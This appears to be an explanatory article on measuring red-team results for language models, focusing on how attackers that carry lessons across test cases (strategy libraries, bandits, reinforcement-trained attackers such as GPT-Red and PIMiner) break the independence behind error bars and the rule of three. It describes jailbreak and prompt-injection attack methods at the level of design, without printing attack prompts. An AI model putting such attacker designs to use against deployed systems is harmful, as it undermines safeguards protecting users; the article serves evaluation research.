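# What red-team results show when the attacker learns across test cases

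## How a red-team test is scored and why independence matters

Red teaming means attacking an AI system to find out how it fails. A red-teamer might try to talk a chatbot into explaining a fraud, or hide a command in a web page to see whether an AI agent that reads the page obeys it (a prompt injection). Red-teamers traditionally produced a list of weaknesses, and now they often report a percentage as well. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) say that researchers routinely use such percentages to argue that one system is safer than another or that a repair has worked, and they think the percentages often don't support those conclusions.

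Some automated attackers carry what worked on one test case over to the next, so their results can depend on each other. The usual error bar on a percentage score is valid only when the results are independent, so it can be wrong for these attackers.

### Target, attacker and judge

The target of a red-team test is the model under attack, together with its settings and standing instructions. An attacker, either a person or another AI model, works through a list of test cases, each with one harmful goal or scenario. An attempt is one attack sent to the target on one case, and a case may take many attempts. A judge, often also a language model, reads the response and decides whether the attack succeeded. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of successes. A campaign is one full run through the list by an attacker starting fresh. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*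 (2026) credits Perez and colleagues (2022) with the basic automated loop, in which one model writes attacks, the target answers, and an evaluator marks the answers.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports attacks on three Anthropic models using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Franco, at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used an open-weight attacker model (one that anybody can download and run) without the usual refusals. In the strongest method, the attacker drafted several prompts for each request and used a running score of the target's replies to drop weak drafts and develop promising ones, for up to three rounds. Five judge models from five vendors then reviewed every apparent success, and Franco counted it only if at least four rated the response harmful. Against Opus 4.8, this left 667 successes,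 an attack success rate (ASR) of 8.52 percent.

Franco reports success rates as shares of attempts, but what counts as an attempt differs between methods. For the search just described, an attempt is a complete search on one request, so the 8.52 percent is a share of test cases. The weakest method put each request into six fixed disguises, and each disguise counts as an attempt. Of its 46,956 attempts, 80 succeeded, or 0.17 percent. Counted by request, that rate could be as high as 1 percent, if each success came from a different request.

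The gap between the two ways of counting widens when the attacker has many tries. If each try on a case succeeds with probability p, at least one of K tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With p at 1 percent and K at 392, that probability is 98 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues took the 392 from a published comparison, where one method scored 89 percent using the best of 392 responses to each prompt and the other scored 31 percent using a single response. They also sent plain harmful requests, without any attack method, to the model Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each at a setting that makes its answers very random. At least one answer counted as a success for 83 percent of the requests. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter, sensibly concludes that nobody should report an attack success rate without its counting rule.

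OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports both kinds of figure for an automated attacker of the same name. GPT-Red succeeded on 84 percent of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13 percent for human red-teamers. Against the later GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.05 percent of its direct prompt injections succeeded, averaged over attempts. The newer model may well be far more robust, but the 84 and 0.05 percent figures differ in model, type of attack and denominator, so their ratio isn't useful.

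The judge matters about as much as the counting rule. Franco kept the individual votes, which show the effect of requiring four out of five to count a failure. On the two methods that all three models faced, Opus 4.8 failed on 5.76 percent of attempts under that rule, 10.39 percent if one vote was enough, and 1.37 percent if the vote had to be unanimous. A judge can also distort a comparison by making different kinds of errors on different targets. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each truly fail half the time, with a judge that is right on 80 percent of responses from either. The judge misses more failures than it wrongly flags for one system and does the reverse for the other, so the measured failure rates are 46 and 60 percent.

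### Finding failures and fixing them

A successful attack proves that a failure is possible, whatever the overall success rate, and the developer will want to fix it. OpenAI shipped a newly trained model for the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas after its internal automated red teaming found a new class of prompt injections. It also used GPT-Red to write attacks for training GPT-5.6, after showing that earlier models did badly against the same attacker. *ReSI* (2026) explicitly describes both uses in its system for repeated safety training, where one attack dataset records the current model's weaknesses and guides its next round of training.

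Developers use the same red-team findings for scoring and training because a recorded success counts towards the ASR and also provides most of a training example: a harmful goal, an attack that works and a response that a judge has marked as bad. Strong attacks also take a lot of computation to find. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with as much computing power as some of its largest runs of post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after its initial training. Discarding the attacks after counting them would be wasteful, but reusing them means that the developer trains against the test used to measure the model.

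### What independence means

Two results are independent if knowing one does not change the odds of the other. For example, if learning that the attack on case 17 worked changes how likely you think the attack on case 18 is to work, the two results are dependent.

People easily confuse independence with all cases having the same odds. Suppose a test has a hundred unrelated cases, and the attack works 90 percent of the time on the easy half and 38 percent of the time on the hard half. The odds are unequal, but once you know which cases are easy, the result of one doesn't help you predict the others. Now suppose the hundred cases are perfect copies of one request that all succeed or fail together, each with a 64 percent chance of success before any is run. The odds are identical, but you know the other ninety-nine results as soon as you see the first.

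Differences in odds between cases have little effect on the accuracy of an error bar. In the mixture of easy and hard cases, the average is again 64 percent, and the standard error (the typical distance between the measured rate and that average) is about 4.0 percentage points. The usual formula, which treats every case as having odds of 64 percent, gives 4.8, so it overstates the uncertainty. For the hundred copies, the true standard error is 48 points, because the hundred results provide only as much information as one.

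Prompts in real test sets are only partly independent, even when the attacker learns nothing. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) point out in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* that people who build adversarial test sets often write prompts around known weaknesses, and that near-duplicates add little information beyond the first. They grouped prompts by similarity in meaning, used the models' results to help estimate the number of groups, and concluded that current approaches can overstate the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. They tested two small models on four sets of attacks, so the exact factors may not apply elsewhere. But the repetition is in the prompts, so it is present whichever model is tested.

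### The usual error bar

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, tested an altered-image attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They counted 64 successes in 100 randomly chosen cases, a rate of 64 percent with a 95 percent Wilson interval of 54.2 to 72.7 percent.

The interval contains every true rate that is reasonably compatible with the count. If m is the measured rate and n the number of cases, its two ends are the values of p that solve

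(m − p)² = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/n

The term p(1 − p)/n is the square of the standard error when the true rate is p, and 95 percent of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its center. At the lower end of the interval, a true rate of 54.2 percent gives a standard error of about 5 points for 100 cases, and the observed 64 percent is 1.96 standard errors above it. At the upper end, a true rate of 72.7 percent gives a standard error of about 4.5 points, and 64 percent is 1.96 standard errors below it. A simpler formula computes the standard error at the measured rate instead, but it fails when successes are rare, and with no successes its interval shrinks to a point. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses Wilson intervals for that reason.

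Dividing by n is correct only if the n results are independent. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, states that the formula requires every attempt to have the same probability of success, and warns that correlated attempts and unequal cases both weaken the interpretation. Correlation is the main concern, for the reasons above.

The interval also doesn't account for how the judge scores success. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy counted an attack as successful when an automatic similarity score reached 0.3. Human annotators roughly agreed with that threshold, putting the ASR at 62 percent. But for a related version of the attack on the same model, raising the threshold to 0.5 cut the ASR from 70 to 31 percent, a much larger change than the interval covers.

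Intervals this wide are normal. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, found that commonly used test sets hold only 100 to 500 harmful prompts. They calculate that 75 successes in 150 attempts give an interval of 41.7 to 58.3 percent, and they expect the true uncertainty to be much larger because real-world prompts may differ from those in the test. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) reports an interval of roughly 8 to 42 percent for a 20 percent success rate over 20 attacks. It pools results from five models to reach 100 trials for each type of attack, but notes that the trials are not fully independent because every model faces the same 20 scenarios.

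When no attack succeeds, the rule of three gives an approximate upper limit on the true success rate. If that rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of n failed attacks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So no success in 300 independent cases puts the rate below about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, because a system with a true rate of 1 percent would withstand all 300 attacks only about one time in twenty. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and gives exact figures of 299 cases for a limit of 1 percent, and a limit of 0.57 percent after no success in 520 cases, the size of the widely used AdvBench set.

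The chance that all 300 attacks fail is (1 − p)^300 only if the failure of one attack doesn't change the next one's chance of success. If all 300 attacks rest on the same idea and fail for the same reason, they are closer to one attack than to 300 independent ones.

### What the result is supposed to be about

How much independence matters depends on the question being asked. Suppose a developer has an archive of 300 old attacks and wants to know how often they work on a new model. The developer can send them all and count the successes. Near-copies in the archive don't matter, because the result describes only those 300 attacks. The only randomness is in the target's answers, and it is independent across attacks if each one is sent in a separate conversation. NIST, the US standards agency, drew a similar distinction for ordinary benchmarks in February 2026. In the summary by the trade outlet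 Executive Gov, "benchmark accuracy" concerns a fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy" concerns a broader population of similar ones.

When the question is what a particular attacker achieves in one campaign, the result depends partly on the attacker's luck. The attacker may hit on a good idea at the third test case in one run and never in another. Kaur therefore counts each campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the last. A second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. *Cortex* treats an adaptive attack path in the same way. The result also depends on the attacker as much as on the target. Franco had to change attacker models between rounds, and warns that the comparison between Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1 is therefore a comparison of target-and-attacker pairs.

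Most readers of a safety report probably want to know what an unknown future attacker will achieve after release. Nobody has a random sample of such attackers to compute an error bar from. Kaur shows that even a test with no harmful responses sets no upper limit on the harm rate under a different distribution of inputs, unless one adds an assumption linking the two distributions. The same 64 successes in 100 can be a precise measurement on the fixed set but only a single observation of the tested attacker, and very weak evidence about future attackers.

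Results from a fixed set of test cases are harder to generalize to a whole attack campaign when the attacker has memory. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) notes that automated methods differ in what they retain for reuse, from single prompts to whole collections of strategies. When an attacker uses on case 18 what it learned on case 17, the results depend on one another, so the n in the error-bar formulas no longer counts independent cases. How far off the error bar is depends on how much the attacker learns and how widely its lessons apply.

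A campaign's results may also fail to carry over to future attackers because the defender has adapted to the one it was tested against. A developer who tests against a persistent attacker (one that keeps its lessons from case to case), repairs what it found and tests again may end up with a system that resists little beyond that attacker's habits. Statisticians call this overfitting, which means fitting the peculiarities of a sample instead of whatever produced it. OpenAI took a useful precaution by measuring its 0.05 percent rate for GPT-5.6 Sol on scenarios held out from training. But the model had also trained on attacks written by GPT-Red, so it had practiced against the same attacker it faced in the test. A rate that low could come from general resistance to prompt injection or from long practice against one opponent, and we can't tell which from the figure alone.

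## How attackers carry lessons from one test case to the next

When an attacker carries lessons from one case to the next, its results depend on one another. But an attacker can also learn only within a case, by adjusting each attempt based on the last reply. If it makes fifteen attempts at each goal and forgets everything before moving on, no case influences the next. Researchers call both kinds of attacker adaptive, so you can't tell from that word alone whether the cases in a test are independent.

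### Learning within a single case

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) presents a benchmark in which an attacker model gets up to 15 rounds to make an AI agent break a rule in one of 21 scenarios. The attacker sees its earlier attempts, the agent's replies and the scorer's feedback, while the agent starts every round afresh. The attackers beat the three target models in 0 to 1 percent of contests when only the first round was counted, and in 7.9 to 16.8 percent when all 15 were. An earlier abstract by Jain and colleagues for the ICML 2026 conference gave the 15-round range as 8.3 to 19.0 percent.

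More rounds raise the success rate even if the attacker learns nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 1.0 percent of first rounds, and at that rate, fifteen independent tries would produce at least one success about 14 percent of the time. That is close to the 16.8 percent measured, so comparing first and later rounds gives only weak evidence of learning. A control experiment on three of the scenarios gives much stronger evidence because it held the number of tries at 15. Attackers that could see their own history won 13 of 36 contests, compared with none of 36 for attackers that couldn't.

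OpenAI ran a similar comparison while developing GPT-Red. An attacker model with fixed weights queried the target a set number of times, either in independent tries or in a sequence where it read each reply before writing the next attack. With the same number of queries, the attacker broke the target on more problems when it worked in sequence, and this advantage grew with more queries. This was also learning within a case, since each problem had its own sequence of queries.

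### Written libraries

*AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024), which several later papers use as a baseline, describes an attacker that writes down what it learns. The attacker first tries each request in a list many times without guidance and logs every prompt, reply and score. It then draws pairs of prompts from the log. When one prompt scored higher than the other, a language model summarizes how the higher-scoring prompt differs, and the system saves the summary as a strategy. It files the strategy under the target's reply to the lower-scoring prompt, converted into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning).

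On a later case, the attacker makes an attempt, and the system searches for strategies stored under replies similar to the one it got. It gives the attacker the strategies that raised the score most, so a refusal on case 40 can retrieve whatever overcame a similar refusal on case 3. If the search finds only weak strategies, the system tells the attacker to avoid them, so failures carry over too. The library keeps growing during the main run, which can go through the whole list several times. From the second pass on, the attack on each request can use lessons from all the others.

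Genesis (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) attacks AI agents that use websites. After each attack, a language model writes a new strategy, as a description or a short program, and stores it with the task and a score out of ten. For the next task, Genesis retrieves the ten strategies whose original tasks were most similar to the new one. It randomly alters the low-scoring strategies and combines the high-scoring ones before writing the attack. Lessons therefore pass mainly between similar tasks, whereas in AutoDAN-Turbo they pass between cases where the target gave similar replies.

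*Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes PIMiner, a prompt-injection attacker with three levels of memory. It keeps a history of the current case, notes on earlier cases in the same run, and a long-term library with a text file for each strategy. Each file gives the targets and tasks the strategy suits, a general recipe, worked examples and known failures. PIMiner updates the library only after finishing a whole set of cases against one target model. It adds each success to an existing file, or starts a new file if the success relied on a new mechanism, and it uses the failures to narrow a strategy's listed scope. On later cases, a separate model picks up to three files for the attacker to read.

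After training on eight pairings of a case set with a target model, PIMiner had found seven distinct strategies, two of which supplied about 80 percent of the examples stored in its library. An attacker using such a library will probably try the same two strategies in many later cases, so many cases would fail together if the target resisted both.

A library can also store complete procedures. *JailbreakSkill* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with 16 "skills" drawn from published attack methods, each a set of instructions for rewriting a harmful request. After one pass through all the requests, the system groups the requests it failed to break by category of harm, and a model diagnoses why the attacks on each group failed. It then writes a new skill by refining an old one, combining several or inventing one. A new skill stays in the library if it breaks at least one of the remaining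 requests, and the system tries it on later categories before writing another.

### Bandits

An attacker can also keep a running estimate of which attacks tend to work, without storing any advice. Statisticians call choosing what to try next a bandit problem, after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines and learns about a machine only by playing it. The gambler has to divide the money between machines that have paid out and machines they have barely played.

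JailbreakSkill uses a bandit to decide which skill to try next. For each skill and category of harm, it computes

average score so far + 0.45 × √(log N / n)

where n is the number of times it has tried that skill in the category and N is the total number of attempts in the category. The second term favors skills with few tries. The system updates the figures after every attempt, and all requests share them, so a later request receives a better ordering of the same skills.

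*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a much larger set of choices. Its system starts from 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics, both collected from the internet for an earlier project, WildTeaming. In each trial, the system draws 500 random combinations of a request and a tactic. A small neural network, with 2,201 adjustable weights, estimates how well each combination will do and how uncertain that estimate is. The system then draws a random score for each combination from a bell curve centred on the estimate, with a wider curve for a less certain estimate, so an uncertain combination sometimes beats one with a higher estimate. An attacker model turns the highest-scoring combination into an attack, and the system uses the judge's verdict to update the network before the next trial.

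The system never reuses a combination that has succeeded, so the network is useful only if it can apply past results to similar combinations. It can do this because it receives requests and tactics as embeddings, which place texts with related meanings close together. A success with one request about fraud therefore raises the network's estimates for similar requests. The attacker model keeps no record of earlier trials and receives only the combination chosen for it, but the trials still depend on each other because earlier results determine that choice.

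### One long context

The simplest form of memory is a single conversation or log that records every attempt across all the test cases. The attacker reads it before writing each new attack. The record is lost when the campaign ends unless someone saves it.

An attacker that keeps the full record has to reread it at every attempt, which Wang and colleagues consider impractical for long campaigns. PIMiner instead keeps compressed notes on earlier cases. When a case ends, the system adds the task, the goal, the full text of the last attack and the attacker's analysis to a block of at most 20,000 characters. The attacker on the next case reads the whole block. PIMiner works on five cases at a time and starts a new one whenever one finishes, so the first five cases begin with no notes and later ones begin with progressively more. How much a case receives depends on which others finished before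 it started.

In another setup that spans cases, OpenAI had GPT-Red try to steal data from a coding agent in ten held-out scenarios. GPT-Red worked through them in sequence, carrying lessons from one to the next and choosing which to attack next. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the lessons were kept in one long context or in separate notes. An attacker that chooses the order can leave a hard scenario until it has learned from easier ones, so its result on that scenario depends on when it attempts it.

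### Changed weights

Reinforcement learning stores lessons in the attacker model's weights. In GPT-Red's training, the attacker receives a scenario and a goal, tries attacks on a defender model and submits a final one. The reward is zero if the final attack breaks the rules of the exercise, and otherwise depends on whether the attack succeeded. The training algorithm then adjusts the attacker's weights to make rewarded behavior more likely, while the defender trains at the same time. The attacker is slightly different in later scenarios, but there is no readable record of what changed or which earlier case was responsible.

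An attacker's weights can store anything from a single attack to a general skill at finding weaknesses. When OpenAI trained an attacker against a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders worked better. In one experiment with nine defenders, attacks found for one defender didn't always work on the other eight, so the attacker had learned to fit its attacks to the opponent. An attacker that relies on one attack will tend to succeed or fail on many test cases for the same reason, while one that probes each target afresh should produce less correlated results.

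Attackers usually stop training before a scored test, and a developer can freeze a library or a bandit in the same way. Once the memory is frozen, the result on case 17 can't change what happens on case 18. But every case still depends on what the attacker learned beforehand, and a second training run might have produced a different attacker.

### How much the carried lessons add

In the most direct experiment, Wang and colleagues gave PIMiner's library to PAIR, an older attacker that revises its prompts within a case and starts every case from nothing. With Gemini 2.5 Flash writing the attacks and GPT-4o-mini as the target, PAIR's ASR rose from 0.14 to 0.52, or from 3 successes to 11 on a test set of 21 scenarios. The library came from other scenarios and other target models, so the gain can't come from having seen the answers. The test is small, though, and Wang and colleagues chose to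 highlight this result from among those for six attacker models.

They also removed parts of PIMiner's memory to see what each contributed. With both the library and the notes on earlier cases, the average ASR on four new target models was 19.8 percentage points higher than with neither when Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the attacks, and 17.8 points higher with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The library and the notes each helped on their own. The benefit from the notes is especially relevant here because the attacker used them to carry lessons between scored cases, while the library stayed frozen during the test.

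Genesis shows a similar pattern on a larger test. Against a web agent running on GPT-4o, Zhang and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 53.0 percent with a library built on separate training tasks, 44.5 percent with a library that started empty and filled up during the test, and 29.9 percent with no library. The 8.5 points between 53.0 and 44.5 come from lessons learned on other tasks. The 14.6 points between 44.5 and 29.9 are harder to interpret because Genesis gets ten attempts at each task and adds to its library after each one, so some of the lessons behind that gain come from earlier attempts at the same task.

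JailbreakSkill measures learning during a test more cleanly. Wen and colleagues compared their bandit with a random ordering of the same 16 skills, allowing up to ten attempts per request. The bandit raised the average attack success rate over eight target models from 63.9 to 72.0 percent on AdvBench and from 60.7 to 68.1 percent on HarmBench. It also needed fewer attempts, 4.14 instead of 5.98 on AdvBench. Because the bandit never tries a skill twice on the same request, its estimates for the untried skills come almost entirely from earlier requests. The gain over random ordering is therefore almost entirely due to carry-over between cases.

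Zymet and colleagues report much larger gains over 10,000 trials, but their bandit chooses the harmful requests as well as the tactics. Against Llama-3-70B, random combination succeeded in 876 trials (8.8 percent), covering 864 different requests. The more aggressive version of the bandit succeeded in 4,500 trials (45.0 percent), covering 1,052 different requests. The success rate rose fivefold, but the number of different requests that succeeded rose by only 22 percent. Much of the apparent improvement came from returning to requests that the target handled badly. This is useful for a developer who wants many examples of a weakness, but it makes the attack success rate a poor measure of how much of the target's behavior is unsafe.

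OpenAI's ten-scenario test compared GPT-Red with an ordinary GPT-5.5 in the same setup, running each three times from a fresh start. Both did about equally well on the easier scenarios, then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. Because both attackers carried lessons from one scenario to the next, the difference shows that GPT-Red was the better attacker, but not how much memory helped. To measure that, OpenAI would have had to run GPT-Red again with its memory wiped between scenarios. The repeated fresh starts do show how much results vary from one whole campaign to another.

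Lessons also carry over from one target model to another. Zymet and colleagues trained their aggressive bandit against Llama-3-70B, froze it, and then tested it against Mistral-7B, where it succeeded in 55.5 percent of trials. A bandit trained on Mistral-7B reached 56.7 percent, and random combination reached 25.2 percent. Transfer from Mistral-7B to Llama-3-70B was weaker, at 25.4 percent, compared with 45.0 percent for a bandit trained on Llama-3-70B. Finished attacks may transfer less well than general lessons. When Jain and colleagues replayed winning sequences word for word, the sequences succeeded in 67 percent of trials on the model they had originally beaten and in 12 percent on the other two.

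### Same cases or fresh ones

A memory can improve an attacker's score on the cases it was built from without helping much on new ones. The experiments differ in whether they control for this and in whether the memory keeps changing during scoring.

| Experiment | Cases that built the memory | Cases that gave the score | Does memory pass between scored cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Genesis with a prepared library | 240 tasks | 600 other tasks | Yes, the library keeps growing |
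| Wang and colleagues, PIMiner | 40 scenarios from two benchmarks | 51 other scenarios from the same benchmarks | Yes, through notes; the library is frozen |
| Wen and colleagues, main result | All requests in the benchmark | The same requests | Yes |
| Wen and colleagues, transfer test | Requests that earlier attacks had failed to break | Held-out requests and 55 from another benchmark | No |
| Zymet and colleagues, 10,000 trials | The trials themselves | The same trials | Yes |
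| Zymet and colleagues, HarmBench test | WildTeaming requests and tactics | 400 HarmBench requests | No |
| OpenAI, ten scenarios | GPT-Red's training scenarios | Ten held-out scenarios | Yes |

JailbreakSkill's main reported gains were measured on the same requests used to develop its skills. Writing new skills raised the attack success rate against GPT-5.4 on AdvBench from 13.9 to 62.5 percent. The system wrote those skills after studying failed attacks on particular requests, kept the ones that then succeeded on some of those requests, and counted those successes in the score. It also made up to 20 further attempts per request. Each success is a real failure of GPT-5.4, but the 62.5 percent figure doesn't estimate how well the skills would work on new requests.

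Wen and colleagues took seven of the most productive new skills and tried each one once on every held-out request. The skills succeeded 36.2 percent of the time on average against the models they had evolved on, and 29.1 percent on requests from a different benchmark. Several skills clearly generalize. But these rates come from single attempts with single skills, so they can't show how much of the increase to 62.5 percent would hold on new requests.

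In their HarmBench test, Zymet and colleagues trained the bandit on WildTeaming material, froze it, and then made it attack each of the 400 HarmBench requests in turn, which stopped it from favoring easy ones. With up to 150 attempts per request, it succeeded on all of them against Mistral-7B and on 93.4 percent against Llama-3-70B. They didn't run random combination under the same rules, so it is unknown how much of that success came from learning.

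An attacker can be strong without remembering earlier test cases. In *Learning to Coordinate*, Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026) describe a team of AI agents whose controller reorganizes them after failed attempts. They trained the controller on requests that didn't overlap with the test sets, then froze it. During the test, they wiped the team's history before every case and every repeat of a case. The team still succeeded in 84.5 percent of runs against Llama-3.1-70B on 159 HarmBench requests, the highest rate of the seven methods they compared. AutoDAN-Turbo, with its library frozen, reached 76.2 percent.

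### Human attackers

People can remember what worked, and a large competition suggests that the same ideas work in many scenarios. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on the 2025 challenge that also supplied test scenarios for GPT-Red and PIMiner. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Dziemian and colleagues identified attack strategies that worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and across several families of models.

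Some of that breadth may come from people deliberately reusing an idea. Dziemian and colleagues warn that participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for others, which would make attacks look more transferable than they are. They also found that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, so many of the successes could come from their favorite ideas.

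The competition results show no sign that participants improved as a group with practice. For every model, successes rose roughly linearly with attempts. But this total could hide individual learning if newcomers kept arriving, or if participants moved on to harder scenarios after solving the easy ones. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates only among attacks on the same model in the same scenario, so an attack copied into another scenario, or slightly reworded in the same one, counts as a separate success.

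## What shared learning does to error bars and sample sizes

Suppose an attacker works through 100 test cases, and its results depend mostly on whether it finds one general strategy near the start. In 30 percent of campaigns it finds the strategy and succeeds on 80 percent of cases, while in the other 70 percent it never finds it and succeeds on only 5 percent. These numbers are invented to allow exact calculations, but real attackers can also rely heavily on a few ideas. PIMiner, for example, got about 80 percent of its stored examples from two strategies.

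The average success rate over many such campaigns is 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 27.5 percent. A lucky campaign ends with about 80 successes and a 95 percent Wilson interval of 71 to 87 percent, and an unlucky one ends with about 5 successes and an interval of 2 to 11 percent. These intervals almost never contain the 27.5 percent average, although they should contain it in 95 percent of campaigns.

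### Correlation within a campaign

Before the campaign starts, the attack on case 18 has a 27.5 percent chance of success. If the attack on case 17 works, the attacker probably has the strategy, and the chance for case 18 rises to 70.5 percent. If the attack on case 17 fails, the chance falls to 11.2 percent. The difference between 70.5 and 11.2 percent, about 0.59, is the intra-cluster correlation, ρ (rho). A cluster is a group of results with something in common, in this case a campaign. ρ is 0 when results are independent and 1 when all the cases in a campaign succeed or fail together.

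The standard calculation also gives 0.59. Two cases in one campaign both succeed with probability 0.3 × 0.80² + 0.7 × 0.05², or 0.194. If they were independent, that probability would be 0.275², or 0.076. The difference, 0.118, is their covariance. Dividing it by the variance of a single result, 0.275 × 0.725 = 0.199, gives a correlation of 0.59.

That is high compared with other fields. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most correlations in practice between 0.00 and 0.20. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives a typical range of 0.01 to 0.10 for learners at the same clinical site or in the same teaching program. Learners at one site share some influences but still differ a lot, whereas an attacker with a general strategy can use it on every remaining case.

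### The design effect

The effect on the error bar follows from the variance of an average. Let each of m results have variance v, and let every pair of results have covariance ρv. There are m variances and m(m − 1) ordered pairs, so the variance of the average is

(mv + m(m − 1)ρv) / m² = (v/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

v/m is the variance of the average when results are independent. The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is called the design effect in survey sampling. Dividing the number of cases by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would estimate the average equally well.

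In the two-state model, the design effect for 100 cases is 1 + 99 × 0.59, or about 60, so the effective sample size is about 1.7. The true standard deviation of a campaign's success rate is about 0.34, but the binomial formula gives 0.045, so error bars based on that formula are too short by a factor of nearly eight.

Running more cases in the same campaign hardly helps, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/ρ. Even a weak correlation costs a lot when the campaign is long:

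| Cases in one campaign | Effective size, ρ = 0.05 | Effective size, ρ = 0.20 | Effective size, ρ = 0.59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 1.7 |

The formula assumes that all pairs of cases in a campaign are about equally correlated. That is true in the two-state model, where the strategy either helps throughout or never appears. It is less accurate for an attacker that keeps only recent notes, since case 90 may owe little to case 3. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, use a version for correlation that changes with distance:

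1 + 2 × Σ (1 − k/n)ρₖ

where ρₖ is the correlation between results k places apart and n is the number of results. If ρₖ is the same at every distance and the sum covers all of them, this reduces to the ordinary design effect. If neighboring cases have a correlation of 0.59 and it shrinks by a tenth with each further step, 100 cases have a design effect of about 12 and are worth between eight and nine independent ones. That is much better than 1.7 but still a long way from 100.

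Bhardwaj and colleagues applied their formula to AI agents doing separate tasks, summing over the ten shortest distances. The largest design effect in 19 sets of results was 1.148, which would lengthen an error bar by only 7 percent. Running many tests in sequence therefore doesn't automatically create much dependence, but an attacker can create it by carrying lessons from one test to the next.

### Estimating the spread from real runs

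With enough clusters, an evaluator can estimate the error bar from the data without assuming a value for ρ. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which add the products of deviations for every pair of results in the same cluster. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error for an Anthropic model was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which has 250 math questions, each in ten languages, it was 1.88 times the ordinary one. Squaring 1.88 gives a design effect of 3.5, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same question. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing model evaluations, now includes the correction.

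But a report on one red-team campaign has only one cluster, so the deviations from the average cancel out and the clustered standard error is essentially zero. Resampling whole clusters fails in the same way because it produces a single-point interval, which *Cortex* warns isn't evidence of certainty. Grouping the attempts by test case avoids the zero standard error and accounts for repeated attempts on the same case, but it still treats different cases as independent.

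Clustered standard errors are unreliable with only a handful of campaigns, because each campaign is one cluster. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites about 50 clusters as the usual minimum. With 11 to 20 clusters, tests that should raise a false alarm 5 percent of the time do so 8 to 12 percent of the time. *Position* (2025) also found that the usual clustered intervals fail on small evaluations, and that a Bayesian model that accounts for the clusters does better.

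*Large Empirical Case Study* (Bhatt, Wood and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence of how much campaigns vary. It reports attacks on an agent running on GPT-4o-mini using Go-Explore, a search method that archives the states it reaches and returns to them to explore further. Two versions ran with five random seeds each. The first averaged 4.6 findings per run with a standard deviation of 6.0, and the second averaged 1.8 with a standard deviation of 1.3. If findings arrived independently at a steady rate, the standard deviations would be about 2.1 and 1.3. The first version therefore varied far more than chance would explain, mostly because one run produced 16 findings, while the second varied about as much as expected. The findings were automatic alerts, and 70 to 90 percent of them were false positives, so this is weak evidence about how often real attacks succeed. It does show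 that a single run can be misleading, as does another set of three runs in which one produced seven findings and the other two produced none.

*Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports steadier results. It tested six combinations of target model and scenario three times each, using attackers driven by language models. The standard deviation of the attack success rate across repeats averaged 7.1 percentage points and never exceeded 11.5. The reported percentages are consistent with runs of only six or ten cases. In runs that short, independent cases with the same chance of success would produce standard deviations of roughly 11 to 20 points. The repeats show no sign that one lucky discovery decided a whole run, although three short runs per combination could easily miss this effect.

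### Clean campaigns

If the model is changed slightly so that campaigns without the strategy never succeed, the average success rate is 24 percent, but 70 percent of campaigns have no successes, whether they run 100 cases or 10,000. After 300 cases without a success, the rule of three would put the success rate below about 1 percent, but the average across campaigns is 24 times that. The rule assumes that each additional case makes a run of no successes less likely, but in this model the probability of such a run never falls below 70 percent.

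Clustering always makes a clean campaign more likely, as Kaur notes. If campaigns have different success rates p, the chance of a clean one is the average of (1 − p)ᵐ, which is always larger than the same expression evaluated at the average p. But how much larger depends on more than ρ. In the original model, where unlucky campaigns still succeed on 5 percent of cases, the chance of 100 failures in a row is 0.7 × 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.4 percent. This is far below 70 percent but still far above the figure for independent cases, which is about one in a hundred trillion.

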